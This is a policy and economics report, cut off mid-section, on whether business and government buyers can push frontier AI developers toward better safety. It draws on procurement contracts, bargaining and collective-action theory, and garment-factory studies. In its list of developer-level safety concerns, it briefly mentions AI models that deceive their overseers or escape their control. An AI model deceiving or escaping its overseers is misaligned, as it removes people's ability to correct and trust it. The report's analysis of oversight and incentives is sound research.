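# Business and government buyers as a source of pressure on AI developers' safety practices

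## What large buyers can ask of an AI developer

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of their income comes from institutional buyers: companies, public agencies, universities and hospitals that buy AI for their own operations or build it into their own products. In other industries, large customers have sometimes changed how their suppliers behave. A clothing brand can tell a factory to unlock its fire exits, and a government can refuse to buy software that blind employees cannot use. Whether buyers could similarly get AI developers to test more carefully or guard their models better depends first on who deals with whom and what buyers would ask for.

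### How a model reaches its buyer

The simplest way for an institution to buy is to sign a contract directly with the developer. It pays for staff accounts, or for a connection that lets its own software send requests to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched packages for hospitals in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. A hospital that buys one of these packages deals with the developer itself and can at least ask it questions.

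Many large organisations instead buy access to a model through a cloud company, such as Microsoft, from which they already rent computing. Microsoft sells Anthropic's Claude models through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The charge appears on the customer's existing Microsoft bill, but Anthropic still runs the model and processes the data. Microsoft advertises this as simpler procurement, which it probably is, but the arrangement also makes it less clear what the customer and the two companies owe one another. In April 2026, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum whether Anthropic's own policy or its terms with Microsoft governed how long Anthropic kept his data (Meyer, 2026, *Clarification Need*).

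Buyers can also get a model as part of other software. Anthropic's models now power parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs. Customers used to opt in and accept Anthropic's terms. Since January 2026, Anthropic has worked as Microsoft's subcontractor under Microsoft's terms, and Microsoft has switched the models on by default for most commercial customers outside the EU, the UK and a few neighbouring countries. So an organisation can start using a frontier model without anyone there deciding to buy one. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes the same pattern in public bodies, which acquire AI features without review through subscriptions, donations and purchases too small for oversight.

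### One hospital, three contracts

Suppose a US hospital group wants software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. It may well ask Epic first. Epic makes the patient-record system with 42 percent of the hospital market, by Fierce Healthcare's figure, and in a survey that Pennic (2026), in *Redesign Health Study*, reported, 71 percent of health systems looked to Epic first when buying AI. (The survey covered only 112 executives, and Redesign Health, which ran it, is in the business of starting health companies, so the number is a rough one.)

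Epic released such a tool, AI Charting, in February 2026, but Epic does not make all of its parts. An Epic spokesperson explained in Digital Health News' *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool* (2025) that Epic's own apps capture the audio and Microsoft supplies the transcription technology. On the AI models, Epic told Fierce Healthcare only that it uses "a variety of different models" through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Some of Epic's earlier AI features ran on Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models (Microsoft, 2023).

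If the model that drafts the notes is also OpenAI's, at least three contracts link the hospital to OpenAI: the hospital's with Epic, Epic's with Microsoft, and Microsoft's with OpenAI. The hospital signs only the first. It may not know which developer supplies the model, and Epic or Microsoft could switch developers in a software update.

Buyers with bigger budgets do not necessarily deal more directly with frontier AI developers. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, whose health system serves more than nine million veterans, is buying note-taking software under a $775.7 million contract. Abridge was one of the winners (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*). It specialises in medical notes and is not a frontier developer.

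Contracts can still pass duties down a chain like this, which lawyers call a flow-down. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a company that handles patient data for a hospital must sign a written contract about it and then bind its own subcontractors to the same restrictions. A cloud company that stores patient data for another vendor has the same legal status as that vendor, according to official guidance quoted by the law firm Mintz (2016). The US health department's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) lists ten things the contract must contain, including safeguards, notice of breaches, and the return or destruction of data when the contract ends.

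All ten concern patient information. Even for that information, the law does not require vendors to hand over documentation or allow audits, as another law firm, ZwillGen, pointed out, so a hospital that wants either has to negotiate for it. The length of the chain therefore makes things harder for the buyer, but an obligation can still reach the developer if somebody at the top writes it into the contract.

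### Terms, evidence and choice

A buyer has roughly three ways to influence a supplier.

A large buyer can set contract terms that it can later enforce. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, recommends that cities list forbidden uses, reserve a right to audit, and control how the system changes after purchase. A hospital could demand that its software supplier, Epic, give 60 days' notice before changing the underlying model, so that doctors can test the new one.

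A large buyer can make **assurance demands**, meaning that it asks for evidence that the vendor does what it says. The evidence might be a test report, an audit or a certificate (ISO/IEC 42001 is a common one for AI). The hospital could ask for the error rate in drafted notes, measured by someone other than Epic. Vendors do not always provide this evidence. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes a public agency that asked a translation software vendor how accurate its product was. The vendor replied that the figure was proprietary, although the agency needed it to compare bids.

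A large buyer can also use **vendor selection**, choosing one company over another or credibly threatening to leave. In government buying, *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) distinguishes between a floor, which a bidder must meet to be eligible, and a discriminator, which improves a bidder's rating. Tillipman thinks the discriminator is often stronger at first, because it changes companies' behaviour before anyone has announced a mandate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a floor in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), which asked President Trump to make federal contracts conditional on a developer completing a pre-release government evaluation and receiving approval.

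These methods depend on one another, because a promise is worth little unless someone checks it, and a bad audit result changes little if the buyer cannot leave. US agencies can in theory decline to extend a contract, but ending one early brings political and legal risk and may interrupt a service that people rely on. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington, warns that these risks may lead agencies to put up with poor AI systems.

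### Whose safety?

The hospital's demands and the one in the letter to Trump all concern safety in some sense, but they would protect different people, and most of what follows depends on that difference.

*Deployment-level safety* is how well a purchased system protects the buyer's own data, users and operations. A buyer who cares about it will want to know:

- whether the vendor keeps prompts and answers, and for how long
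- in which country the vendor processes the data
- whether the vendor trains its models on that data
- which employees can use the system, and which files it can reach
- how quickly the vendor reports a breach
- how often the output is wrong, and whether it is worse for some groups of people

*Developer-level safety* is what the developer does about risks to everyone, including people who have never bought anything from it. Here the questions are whether the developer:

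- tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack
- checks whether a model deceives the people overseeing it or escapes their control
- lets outsiders examine a model before release
- protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves who could then run it without safeguards
- restricts how its own staff use powerful models that it has not released
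- delays or cancels a release when the tests go badly

Some of this already happens without help from buyers. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had had similar agreements since 2024. The office in charge, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tillipman. But in June, Tillipman adds, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on its assessments for now, so ordinary customers have less information.

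Even with the best contract it could hope for, the hospital could not tell from its own files whether the developer at the end of the chain had skipped its biological-weapons tests or left the weights on a badly guarded server. That contract would have the vendor delete every recording within a day, keep the data in the United States, report breaches within hours and pay an independent auditor to count the errors. A company that buys Claude through Foundry is in the same position. According to its announcement, Microsoft offers such customers useful protections, including access controls, a choice of data zones, the option that Anthropic retains no prompts, and a monitor that can block answers that break the customer's rules. But to learn what Anthropic found in its tests for dangerous abilities, the customer would have to read what Anthropic publishes for everyone.

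The two overlap somewhat, so a buyer acting only in its own interest may push for some developer-level safety without meaning to. Someone who breaks into the developer's systems might steal customers' data along with the model's weights, and no hospital wants a model that deceives its overseers. But it is hard to see why such a buyer would ask for biological-weapons tests, which don't make a model better at writing doctors' notes.

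### The case for buying as governance

Advocates of public purchasing power argue that a government can shape AI through what it buys, without waiting for a new law. Polsky and Doty, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, note that the US federal government spends nearly $700 billion a year on outside contractors. They argue that states and cities can influence vendors too, because technology companies do not want to build one product for Los Angeles and another for San Francisco, and public agencies are a significant part of their customer base. If enough agencies ask for the same thing, vendors should find it easiest to supply it to everybody.

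The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 150 state and local agencies led by the city of San José (where Doty works), has tried to put this into practice. It wrote a standard fact sheet where vendors describe a system's training data, performance and biases, and contract clauses that require them to fill it in and keep it accurate.

Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues worry more about the buyers. Federal agencies have too few people with the time or expertise to oversee AI vendors, so they mostly let vendors design and run the evaluations of their own products. The proposed remedies include a standard questionnaire for vendors, government evaluation before the award and monitoring after it, and independent audits. The report also suggests a shared certification modelled on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, so that agencies don't each have to repeat the whole evaluation.

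Government AI contracts seem to have room for improvement. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77 percent of the provisions as boilerplate. Only 5.3 percent dealt with transparency, 3.0 percent with cybersecurity and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that governments should use contracts to demand independent evaluation, because this creates paid work for evaluators and because such demands survive changes of government better than standalone AI laws do.

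An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to let the government examine their most powerful models before release, and stated that this was not a licensing scheme. Tillipman argues that government purchasing could make the examination compulsory anyway, even for a developer that never signs a government contract, because contractors would pass the demand on to their suppliers. She cites as a precedent Section 508, a US law that made federal agencies buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to make their products accessible to everyone than to maintain a separate product line for the government.

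The comparison is imperfect because a buyer can try out an accessible program but not the security around a developer's model weights. It may also understate how much one buyer can achieve. A developer cannot protect its weights for one customer and leave them exposed for the rest, so if one buyer persuaded it to protect them better, everyone would benefit.

### Buyers pay for their own protection

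Few buyers, however, have a reason to ask. Even the advocates' proposals are mostly about accuracy, bias and what happens when a system wrongs someone. Those concerns are sensible for a city buying a chatbot, but they cover only deployment. Polsky and Doty observe that national governments are leading on catastrophic risk. Of the proposals above, only the letter to Trump and the executive order, as Tillipman describes it, clearly cover what a developer does before release.

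Buyers sometimes reject a vendor for narrow, self-interested reasons. InfoQ (2026) quoted an anonymous practitioner on Reddit whose client, a big Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of concerns about where the bank's data might go. This is only one comment, but it illustrates the point above that buyers select vendors to protect themselves.

Anthropic's reputation for safety seems to attract customers, which is a more hopeful sign. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits this reputation with helping the company win over big business, and Fortune (2026) wrote that it reassures corporate buyers that Anthropic's models are less risky than its competitors'. But these buyers may be thinking only of risks to themselves. A bank could prefer Claude because it expects fewer leaks and embarrassing mistakes, without considering whether the model's weights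 could be stolen.

Public agencies might do better, since protecting the public is part of their job. But a government can use its purchasing power against a developer's safeguards. The digital-rights group EFF interprets draft federal purchasing rules as forcing vendors to disable guardrails that block a government request.

A private buyer seems to have little incentive to demand better security. If the hospital insisted on better protection for the model's weights, it would use its lawyers' time and might pay a higher price or lose the product it wanted. Nearly all of the benefit would be an externality, meaning that it would go to people outside the transaction. If another customer made the demand first, the hospital would get its small share of the benefit without having to make the demand itself.

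## Economic theory of when customers can change a supplier's conduct

Economists have studied powerful customers mainly through the prices they get. In *American Capitalism* (1952), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the best answer to economic power is to build *countervailing power* on the other side of the market. His examples included a national grocery chain that won discounts from food producers and big carmakers that won them from steel companies. The idea is still controversial, partly because economists have no standard model of bargaining between a few large sellers and a few large buyers (Snyder, *Countervailing Power*, 2008).

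Size can help a buyer for several reasons. A large buyer may cost less per unit to serve, and it may be able to threaten to make the product itself. If talks with it fail, the supplier has a large quantity left over and must cut prices to sell it elsewhere. Small buyers can get some of the same effect by pooling their orders and giving them all to one supplier. But in the drug and hospital markets that Snyder reviews, large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed with one another.

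A safety measure such as better-guarded model weights also differs from the grocery chain's discount because it helps the buyer's competitors as much as the buyer. Galbraith's theory therefore helps to explain how strong a buyer is, but not whether the buyer would use that strength to make other people safer.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how customers respond when they are unhappy with a product's quality, rather than its price. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and press for improvement (voice). Hirschman thought that people worried about dangerous cars could band together and press manufacturers for safer ones. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) turns this idea into a formal model, tests it on tweets to US airlines, and concludes that voice is more likely in concentrated markets. This is mildly encouraging for frontier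 AI, which few companies sell. But unlike airline passengers, who know when their flight is late, AI customers do not know when a developer has skipped a test.

### The developer's decision

A simple model puts some of this together. Suppose several buyers ask a developer for a safety measure and say that they may take their business elsewhere if it refuses. The developer gives way when

m × Σ(pᵢ × rᵢ) > C

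Here rᵢ is what buyer i spends with the developer in a year, and pᵢ is the chance that the buyer leaves if the developer refuses. The developer's margin, m, is the share of that revenue left after the cost of serving the buyer. C is the yearly cost of the safety measure. The sum Σ runs over all the buyers who make the demand, so the left side is the yearly profit the developer expects to lose by refusing.

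The numbers here and below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the measure costs $200 million a year, the margin is 0.6, and each buyer spends $50 million a year. A buyer who is certain to leave puts $30 million of annual profit at risk, so it takes seven such buyers, with $210 million at risk, to exceed the cost of the measure. If each buyer has only a 0.2 chance of leaving, each puts an expected $6 million at risk, and it takes 34 of them.

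The same spending therefore puts much more or less pressure on a supplier depending on how believable the threat to leave is. A single buyer could change the supplier's conduct alone, but it would have to spend more than $333 million a year and be certain to leave if the supplier didn't change.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the developer cares only about profit and that nobody replaces the customers who leave. A developer short of computing power might resell much of what a departing customer had been using, whereas a supplier of ordinary goods can be left with unsold stock, which gives large buyers leverage. If the developer could replace half of the lost profit, it would take 14 determined buyers instead of seven to change its conduct.

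C also varies widely between measures. Delaying a new model could drive away customers who want it now, and C includes the profit lost on them. A measure that attracts new customers, or that the developer already partly wanted, has a lower net cost, so it takes less customer pressure to bring about.

### Why buyers wait for one another

For developer-level safety, pᵢ is likely to be small. A buyer decides whether to leave only after the developer has refused its demand. Leaving means bearing the whole switching cost: new contracts, rewritten software, retrained staff and perhaps a worse model. In return the buyer gets almost nothing, since its departure alone does not make any developer's weights more secure. The developer can work this out too, and may refuse because it expects the buyer to stay. A government that expects to bargain with the same companies for decades might leave anyway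 to make its next threat believable, but a hospital seems unlikely to do so.

By contrast, a buyer can credibly threaten to leave over how a developer handles the buyer's own data, because leaving is worth the trouble. If one developer insists on keeping a bank's prompts and a competitor will delete them, the bank gets what it wanted by switching.

The economist Mancur Olson described the general version of the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not pursue their shared interests, even if they all agree on the goal, unless someone compels them or offers each a separate reward. Once the benefit exists, nobody can keep it from those who did not contribute. His argument challenged the common assumption that groups pursue their shared interests just as individuals pursue their own.

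Olson also worked out that one member will provide the benefit alone if its share of the group's gain is worth more than the full cost of providing it. This condition is F > K/V, where V is the gain to the whole group, F is the member's fraction of that gain, and K is the cost to the member.

Suppose that better protection of an AI developer's weights is worth $1 billion a year to the world, five times what it costs the developer. Suppose also that demanding it costs a buyer $5 million, including lawyers' time and the risk of having to switch developers. The buyer would need more than 0.5 percent of the world's benefit to come out ahead. A company that receives one ten-thousandth of the benefit would gain $100,000, for a net loss of $4.9 million. Even a buyer with a large enough share of the benefit would have to be a large enough customer to change the developer's mind, or persuade other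 buyers to join.

The number of buyers therefore matters for more than the revenue a supplier could lose. Olson thought the outcome was uncertain when one member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to the others. Each member may keep contributing for fear that the rest will stop if it stops. Seven large buyers could plausibly keep up pressure for this reason. Among hundreds of small buyers, no single buyer's silence makes any difference, and Olson predicted that they would not act together without compulsion or a separate reward.

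Small groups usually provide less of a shared benefit than would be best for them collectively, and the member with the most to gain contributes a disproportionate share while smaller members enjoy the result. A coalition that needs every member is also fragile, because any of them can hold out for better terms. If a coalition needs seven buyers, it is safer with ten willing to join. Buyers who want better-guarded model weights have no reason to exclude anyone. Olson observed that the same firms may keep newcomers out when they want a higher price for their product, yet welcome everyone when they lobby for lower taxes.

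A law could get around this problem by obliging buyers to make the demand. An association could do so by tying the demand to something members want for themselves, such as cheaper contracts, and an existing association has already done much of the work of organising. Olson also considered his theory not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious organisations. Some universities, charitable hospitals and public agencies may be more like these than like profit-seeking firms, so the theory gives less reason for pessimism about them.

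### When the measure also helps the buyer

A private benefit can change the result. Suppose that the better security also protects the buyer's own records, which the buyer values at $8 million a year. The buyer then gains more than the $5 million it spends on the demand, whatever other buyers do, and outsiders are protected too. This is probably the most promising way for ordinary self-interest to improve developer-level safety, but it works only for measures that protect both buyers and outsiders, so it gives buyers little reason to demand biological-weapons tests.

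A buyer's influence also depends on whether the developer can supply the measure to one customer at a time. An option to delete a single customer's prompts might cost the developer $1 million a year. A buyer spending $50 million, with a 20% chance of leaving, puts $6 million of profit at risk and can win that option by itself. The developer can't protect its weights for just one customer, so it compares a single cost with the combined profit at risk from all buyers, and each buyer is tempted to wait for the others to demand the protection. Even if buyers cared equally about both measures, the model would predict many contracts about data and few about weights.

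Suppliers may invest too little in safety even when the harm falls on their own customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a single AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on model safety. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, and the firms can pay for further safety training before they compete for customers. In the basic version, accidents cost the firms money but cost the provider nothing directly.

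Competition generally pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider, however, may invest too little, because the fees do not fully repay it for the value its safety work creates. Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The model is still a useful comparison, because customers have a reason to pay for preventing these errors. When the harm falls on outsiders, the provider does not receive even partial payment for preventing it.

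### Qualities that a buyer cannot check

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer keeps its promises, but a buyer may have no way of knowing whether it does. You can inspect a shirt before buying it, and you find out whether a restaurant is good by eating there, but after a car repair you may never learn whether the car needed a new part. Economists call this third kind of product a *credence good*. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* lists the provision of software among the prime examples.

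*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) models the conditions under which a market can keep expert sellers honest. Customers must be alike, and it must make sense for them to get the diagnosis and the treatment from the same seller. In addition, either customers must be able to verify what the seller did, or the seller must be liable for giving a cheap treatment when the customer needed an expensive one. The paper opens with an everyday example of verification, asking the mechanic to put the old part in your trunk so that you at least know something was replaced.

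A frontier developer's security practices fit this last condition badly. There is no old part to look at, and the buyer is in one respect worse off than the motorist, who at least notices if the car breaks down again. (Whether contracts make developers liable for such failures is a question for the later section on commercial terms.)

In the bargaining model, a developer that promises the measure and does not carry it out saves C and loses business only if someone finds out. Its expected loss is therefore the profit at risk multiplied by the chance of detection. If buyers would discover a broken promise one time in four, the number of determined buyers needed rises from seven to 27, and the number of half-hearted ones from 34 to 134. Reliable inspection could thus strengthen the buyers' position as much as recruiting many more of them.

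Reputation is a weak substitute for knowing a product's quality. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that customers can observe the reputation of a firm or an industry more readily than the quality of a particular product. When companies share a reputation, a careless one benefits from its competitors' precautions. Business customers cannot easily correct for this, because AI systems are complex, change quickly and come with little information about their training data.

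An outside party may be able to give buyers the information they lack about a supplier's conduct. *Saints and Markets* (Feddersen and Gilligan, 2001) presents a theoretical model in which an activist who informs buyers can change what firms do. Companies can even come to compete on a quality that buyers never observe, before or after the purchase. The idea is attractive for AI safety because a trusted outside group could inspect developers on behalf of thousands of customers. However, the group would need access to the developers, and the customers would need to care about what it found.

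One experiment suggests that imperfect information can be useful. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), participants chose whether to rely on AI systems of unknown quality. Partial disclosure markedly improved the results by steering people away from bad systems. But the bad systems performed badly for the people relying on them, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also avoid a system that worked well for them but endangered strangers.

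### The argument for governing AI through markets

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the most direct case for buyers' influence. It argues that uncertainty about risk discourages companies from adopting AI, so developers that reduce this uncertainty should win more contracts, raise money more easily and get better terms, and competitors should copy them. The paper describes how markets can apply this pressure through insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence, all of which depend on developers publishing comparable information about risks.

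Tomei and colleagues cite the US military as an example of procurement pressure, since its $916 billion budget gives suppliers a strong reason to meet its standards. They also cite Walmart and Apple, which set labour and environmental requirements for their suppliers, and NASA's Apollo programme, whose strict purchasing rules improved the reliability of aerospace technology. They suggest that AI buyers could similarly require developers to meet risk benchmarks before competing for contracts.

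The argument is persuasive for risks that fall on the buyer. The paper values an AI investment as E − λσ, where E is the expected return, σ measures how much the return might vary, and λ is how strongly the buyer dislikes that variation. A hospital that expects a return of $10 million, with σ of $4 million and λ of 0.5, would value the investment at $8 million. A more dependable system that halves σ would be worth $9 million, so the hospital should be willing to pay up to $1 million more for it.

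Suppose instead the developer halves the chance that someone steals its weights and uses them to attack a power grid in another country. The hospital's E and σ barely change, so it should pay almost nothing for this improvement. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E leaves out externalities unless someone explicitly adds them. They do not explain why an ordinary buyer would add them, which is the main gap in their argument when it is applied to developer-level safety.

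Most of their examples involve the private benefit that is missing here. NASA wanted its own rockets to work, and could test an engine before anyone flew on it. The military wants equipment that its own forces can rely on. The military's total budget overstates its leverage over any one AI developer, because rᵢ counts only what the buyer spends with that developer. Walmart's and Apple's labour standards are a closer parallel, because the workers who benefit are not the customers. The next section covers factory studies of how much those standards achieved.

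The proposal for standard disclosures is stronger. It would help with the checking problem and let many buyers use the same information instead of each paying to collect its own. One suggested item, how much computing power a developer uses for safety work each quarter, directly concerns developer-level safety. Published figures can still be misleading, and Tomei and colleagues worry about "safety washing", where companies comply superficially. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. The theory above supports their caution, since better information helps a buyer see which developer is safer but doesn't give it a reason to pay for the difference.

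### Conditions for leverage

The theory suggests that buyers are more likely to change a developer's conduct under these conditions:

- The profit that the developer would lose by refusing is large compared with the cost of the measure.
- Buyers can afford to leave, and a competitor offers what they are asking for.
- The measure benefits the buyers themselves, or a law or their own mission gives them another reason to insist on it.
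- Someone competent can check whether the developer has carried it out.
- A few large buyers are enough, or an organisation can hold a larger group together.
- For the public to benefit, the developer must apply the measure to everyone, not only to the customers who asked.

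## Factory studies: what brand pressure did for workers

Clothing brands are probably the best-studied example of buyers trying to change how their suppliers treat other people. In the 1990s, campaigners publicised low pay and bad conditions in the Asian factories that made shoes and clothes for Nike, Reebok and Adidas. Nike mostly bought from factories that other companies owned, but its name was on the shoes, so the campaigners went after Nike. (Students made similar demands of universities, which license their logos to clothing makers.)

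Nike and other brands responded with codes of conduct, which set rules for suppliers on pay, hours and safety, and with factory audits, which are one- or two-day visits by inspectors to check compliance. Electronics companies later faced much the same pressure and responded in much the same way. After a series of suicides in 2010 at Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, Apple was heavily criticized, and in 2012 it brought in the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring group, to inspect Foxconn's factories.

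The brands had a reason of their own to act, which the hospital in the earlier example lacks. Campaigners had made a supplier's bad conduct expensive for the brand, because shoppers might blame the brand for a factory fire.

### Wages in Indonesia

Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, measured the effects of the early campaigns in Indonesia. They compared wage growth in foreign-owned and exporting firms before and after the campaigns began, both in the regions and sectors that activists targeted and in others. Real wages rose a lot at the targeted firms. Profits and investment fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment.

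The Indonesian government was raising the minimum wage in the same period, which makes the campaigns' effect harder to isolate. Harrison and Scorse separated the two in manufacturing data from 1990 to 1996 by using the fact that the minimum wage applied across the country, while the campaigns concentrated on certain plants. In an earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), they estimated that the two together raised real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants by 50 percent. Some unskilled workers lost their jobs because of the higher minimum wage. The campaigns apparently caused no net job losses, because surviving plants hired enough people to make up for the closures, though some plants probably left Indonesia.

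This is encouraging evidence that pressure on a brand can reach workers several steps away. But activists did not choose their targets at random. If they chose plants that were about to raise wages anyway, such as fast-growing ones, the comparison would overstate the campaigns' effect.

### What audits achieve and what they miss

Audits became the standard way for a brand to enforce its code. In *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, Locke, Qin and Brause (2007) studied their effect using Nike's own records, which covered more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. They found that monitoring alone achieved little, despite Nike's considerable effort and expense. Conditions improved much more where suppliers also got help with scheduling, quality and efficiency. A factory that plans badly will keep demanding overtime however often someone inspects it. But this help was not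 assigned at random, so the suppliers who received it may have been the ones most willing to change.

The audit records are also doubtful, because what a report contains depends partly on who does the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had less experience or training, when all their members were men, when someone on the team had visited that supplier before, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit. The researchers could not observe the true number of violations at any factory, so they could not tell how many a team missed. But the sex of the auditors should not affect whether a factory pays its overtime, so at least some of these differences must come from the auditing. Auditors have also told Human Rights Watch that they were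 asked to delete findings, or to report the more serious ones orally and leave them out of the written report.

Factories can deceive auditors too. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, 2019) describes a supplier that gave auditors time sheets showing no Sunday work. The auditors caught the lie because the factory's quality-control records showed workers inspecting goods on Sundays.

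### Rana Plaza and the Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* notes that many large buyers in the country already had their own monitoring programmes. Within weeks, European brands and global trade unions agreed on a different approach, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

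In an ordinary voluntary audit, the brand writes the code of conduct, hires the auditor, keeps the report and decides what to do about it, and nobody can make it act. If ten brands buy from the same factory, ten auditors may inspect it, and the workers may never learn what any of them found.

The Accord changed each of these steps. The brands signed a contract with the unions, which could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises. In 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case. One team of engineers inspected each factory on behalf of all the brands, and the Accord published the results with a repair plan. Brands had to stop buying from a factory that refused to make the repairs. They also had to agree to prices or financing that let a factory afford the repairs, so that a supplier could not refuse just by saying it lacked the money.

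This last promise seems to have been the weakest in practice. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) reports that factories paid for most of the repairs themselves while buyers kept pressing them for lower prices. Some factories raised workers' production targets to cover the expense, and others closed.

Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because of the unions' role and the arbitration clause. Walmart, Gap, Target and others instead set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It eventually had 29 members and covered 600 to 700 factories. Its members made weaker commitments, but under one strong rule, a factory that failed to comply lost all 29 customers at once. The Alliance suspended 179 factories under this rule. Because members had committed in advance, none had to decide alone whether leaving a particular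 factory was worth the trouble.

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and 22 of its members moved to a successor called Nirapon. In 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, which factory owners, brands and unions run together, took over the Accord's inspections in Bangladesh. The brands' binding promises continued in the International Accord of 2021, which expanded to Pakistan in 2023. The brands and unions renewed it in November 2023 for three years, with an automatic three-year extension from November 2026. Few other industries have copied the Accord. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* observes that no alternative to ordinary company codes and audits, including enforceable brand agreements, has spread very far.

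### What changed for Bangladeshi workers

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, used six rounds of Bangladesh's national labour survey to estimate the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse. They took the change in garment workers' conditions in the districts that contain most of the export factories and subtracted the change for other workers in the same districts. They then calculated the same difference for the rest of the country and subtracted that too. The result should be the effect of the international attention, unless something else affected garment workers in those districts specifically at the same time.

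Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain that size would move a worker from the middle to a better position than about 79 percent of workers. Wages rose by about 10 percent, although economists often expect employers to pay for better conditions by cutting wages.

The brands deserve only part of the credit for this. The government raised the garment industry's minimum wage by 77 percent in December 2013, and the study measures the combined effect of this rise, the inspections and the bad publicity. The wage result also depends on the method. In the 2020 version, Bossavie and colleagues compared garment workers with a weighted mix of workers from other industries and found that women's wages rose at first but had fallen well below the comparison group's by 2016. Working conditions improved under both methods, so that finding is more reliable.

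The finding also concerns everyday conditions. The index in the 2020 version combined sick leave, maternity leave, injuries, abuse and reported dangers such as fumes. The Accord's main purpose was to make buildings less likely to collapse, and a survey of workers cannot show whether that happened. An engineer can check the columns, but a disaster on this scale is so rare that a few years without one are little evidence that the risk has fallen.

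Researchers disagree about the effect on jobs. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, a study from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute in Virginia, estimated that the response to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3 percent fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3 percent fewer garment jobs by 2017. Bossavie and colleagues also reported a drop in the number of registered factories, but found only a short dip in employment, which ended by 2015. Both findings could be roughly right, because employment in the industry had been growing by 15.5 percent a year since the early 1980s. If it merely levelled off, it would look stable in the raw figures but fall far below a forecast of continued growth. The Mercatus estimate would then depend on whether that growth would otherwise have continued, which would still need to be shown.

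The closures may also have involved *leakage*, in which a banned practice moves to suppliers that the rule does not cover. Bossavie and colleagues cite an estimate that 54 percent of Bangladesh's garment factories in 2015 were unregistered subcontractors. Conditions in these factories are generally worse, and the inspections mostly covered other factories.

### A randomised trial of safety committees

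Boudreau's study has the strongest design of any here, because factories came under pressure in random order. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories with at least 50 workers to set up safety committees of workers and managers, but the government barely enforced the law. The Alliance decided to enforce it on its members' suppliers. Boudreau persuaded the Alliance to let her randomise the order, and in 2017 and 2018 she followed 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. In 41 of them, the Alliance trained some committee members for two days, approved a plan of action and monitored the committee for six months. The factory had to send evidence within days of each meeting and each risk assessment, and repeated failure could lead to suspension. The other 43 factories got the same programme after the study.

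All but one of the factories already had a committee on paper when the trial began, but in 10 percent the committee had never met, and in another 16 percent it had met only once. Researchers call this *decoupling*, which means formally adopting a standard without changing practice to match.

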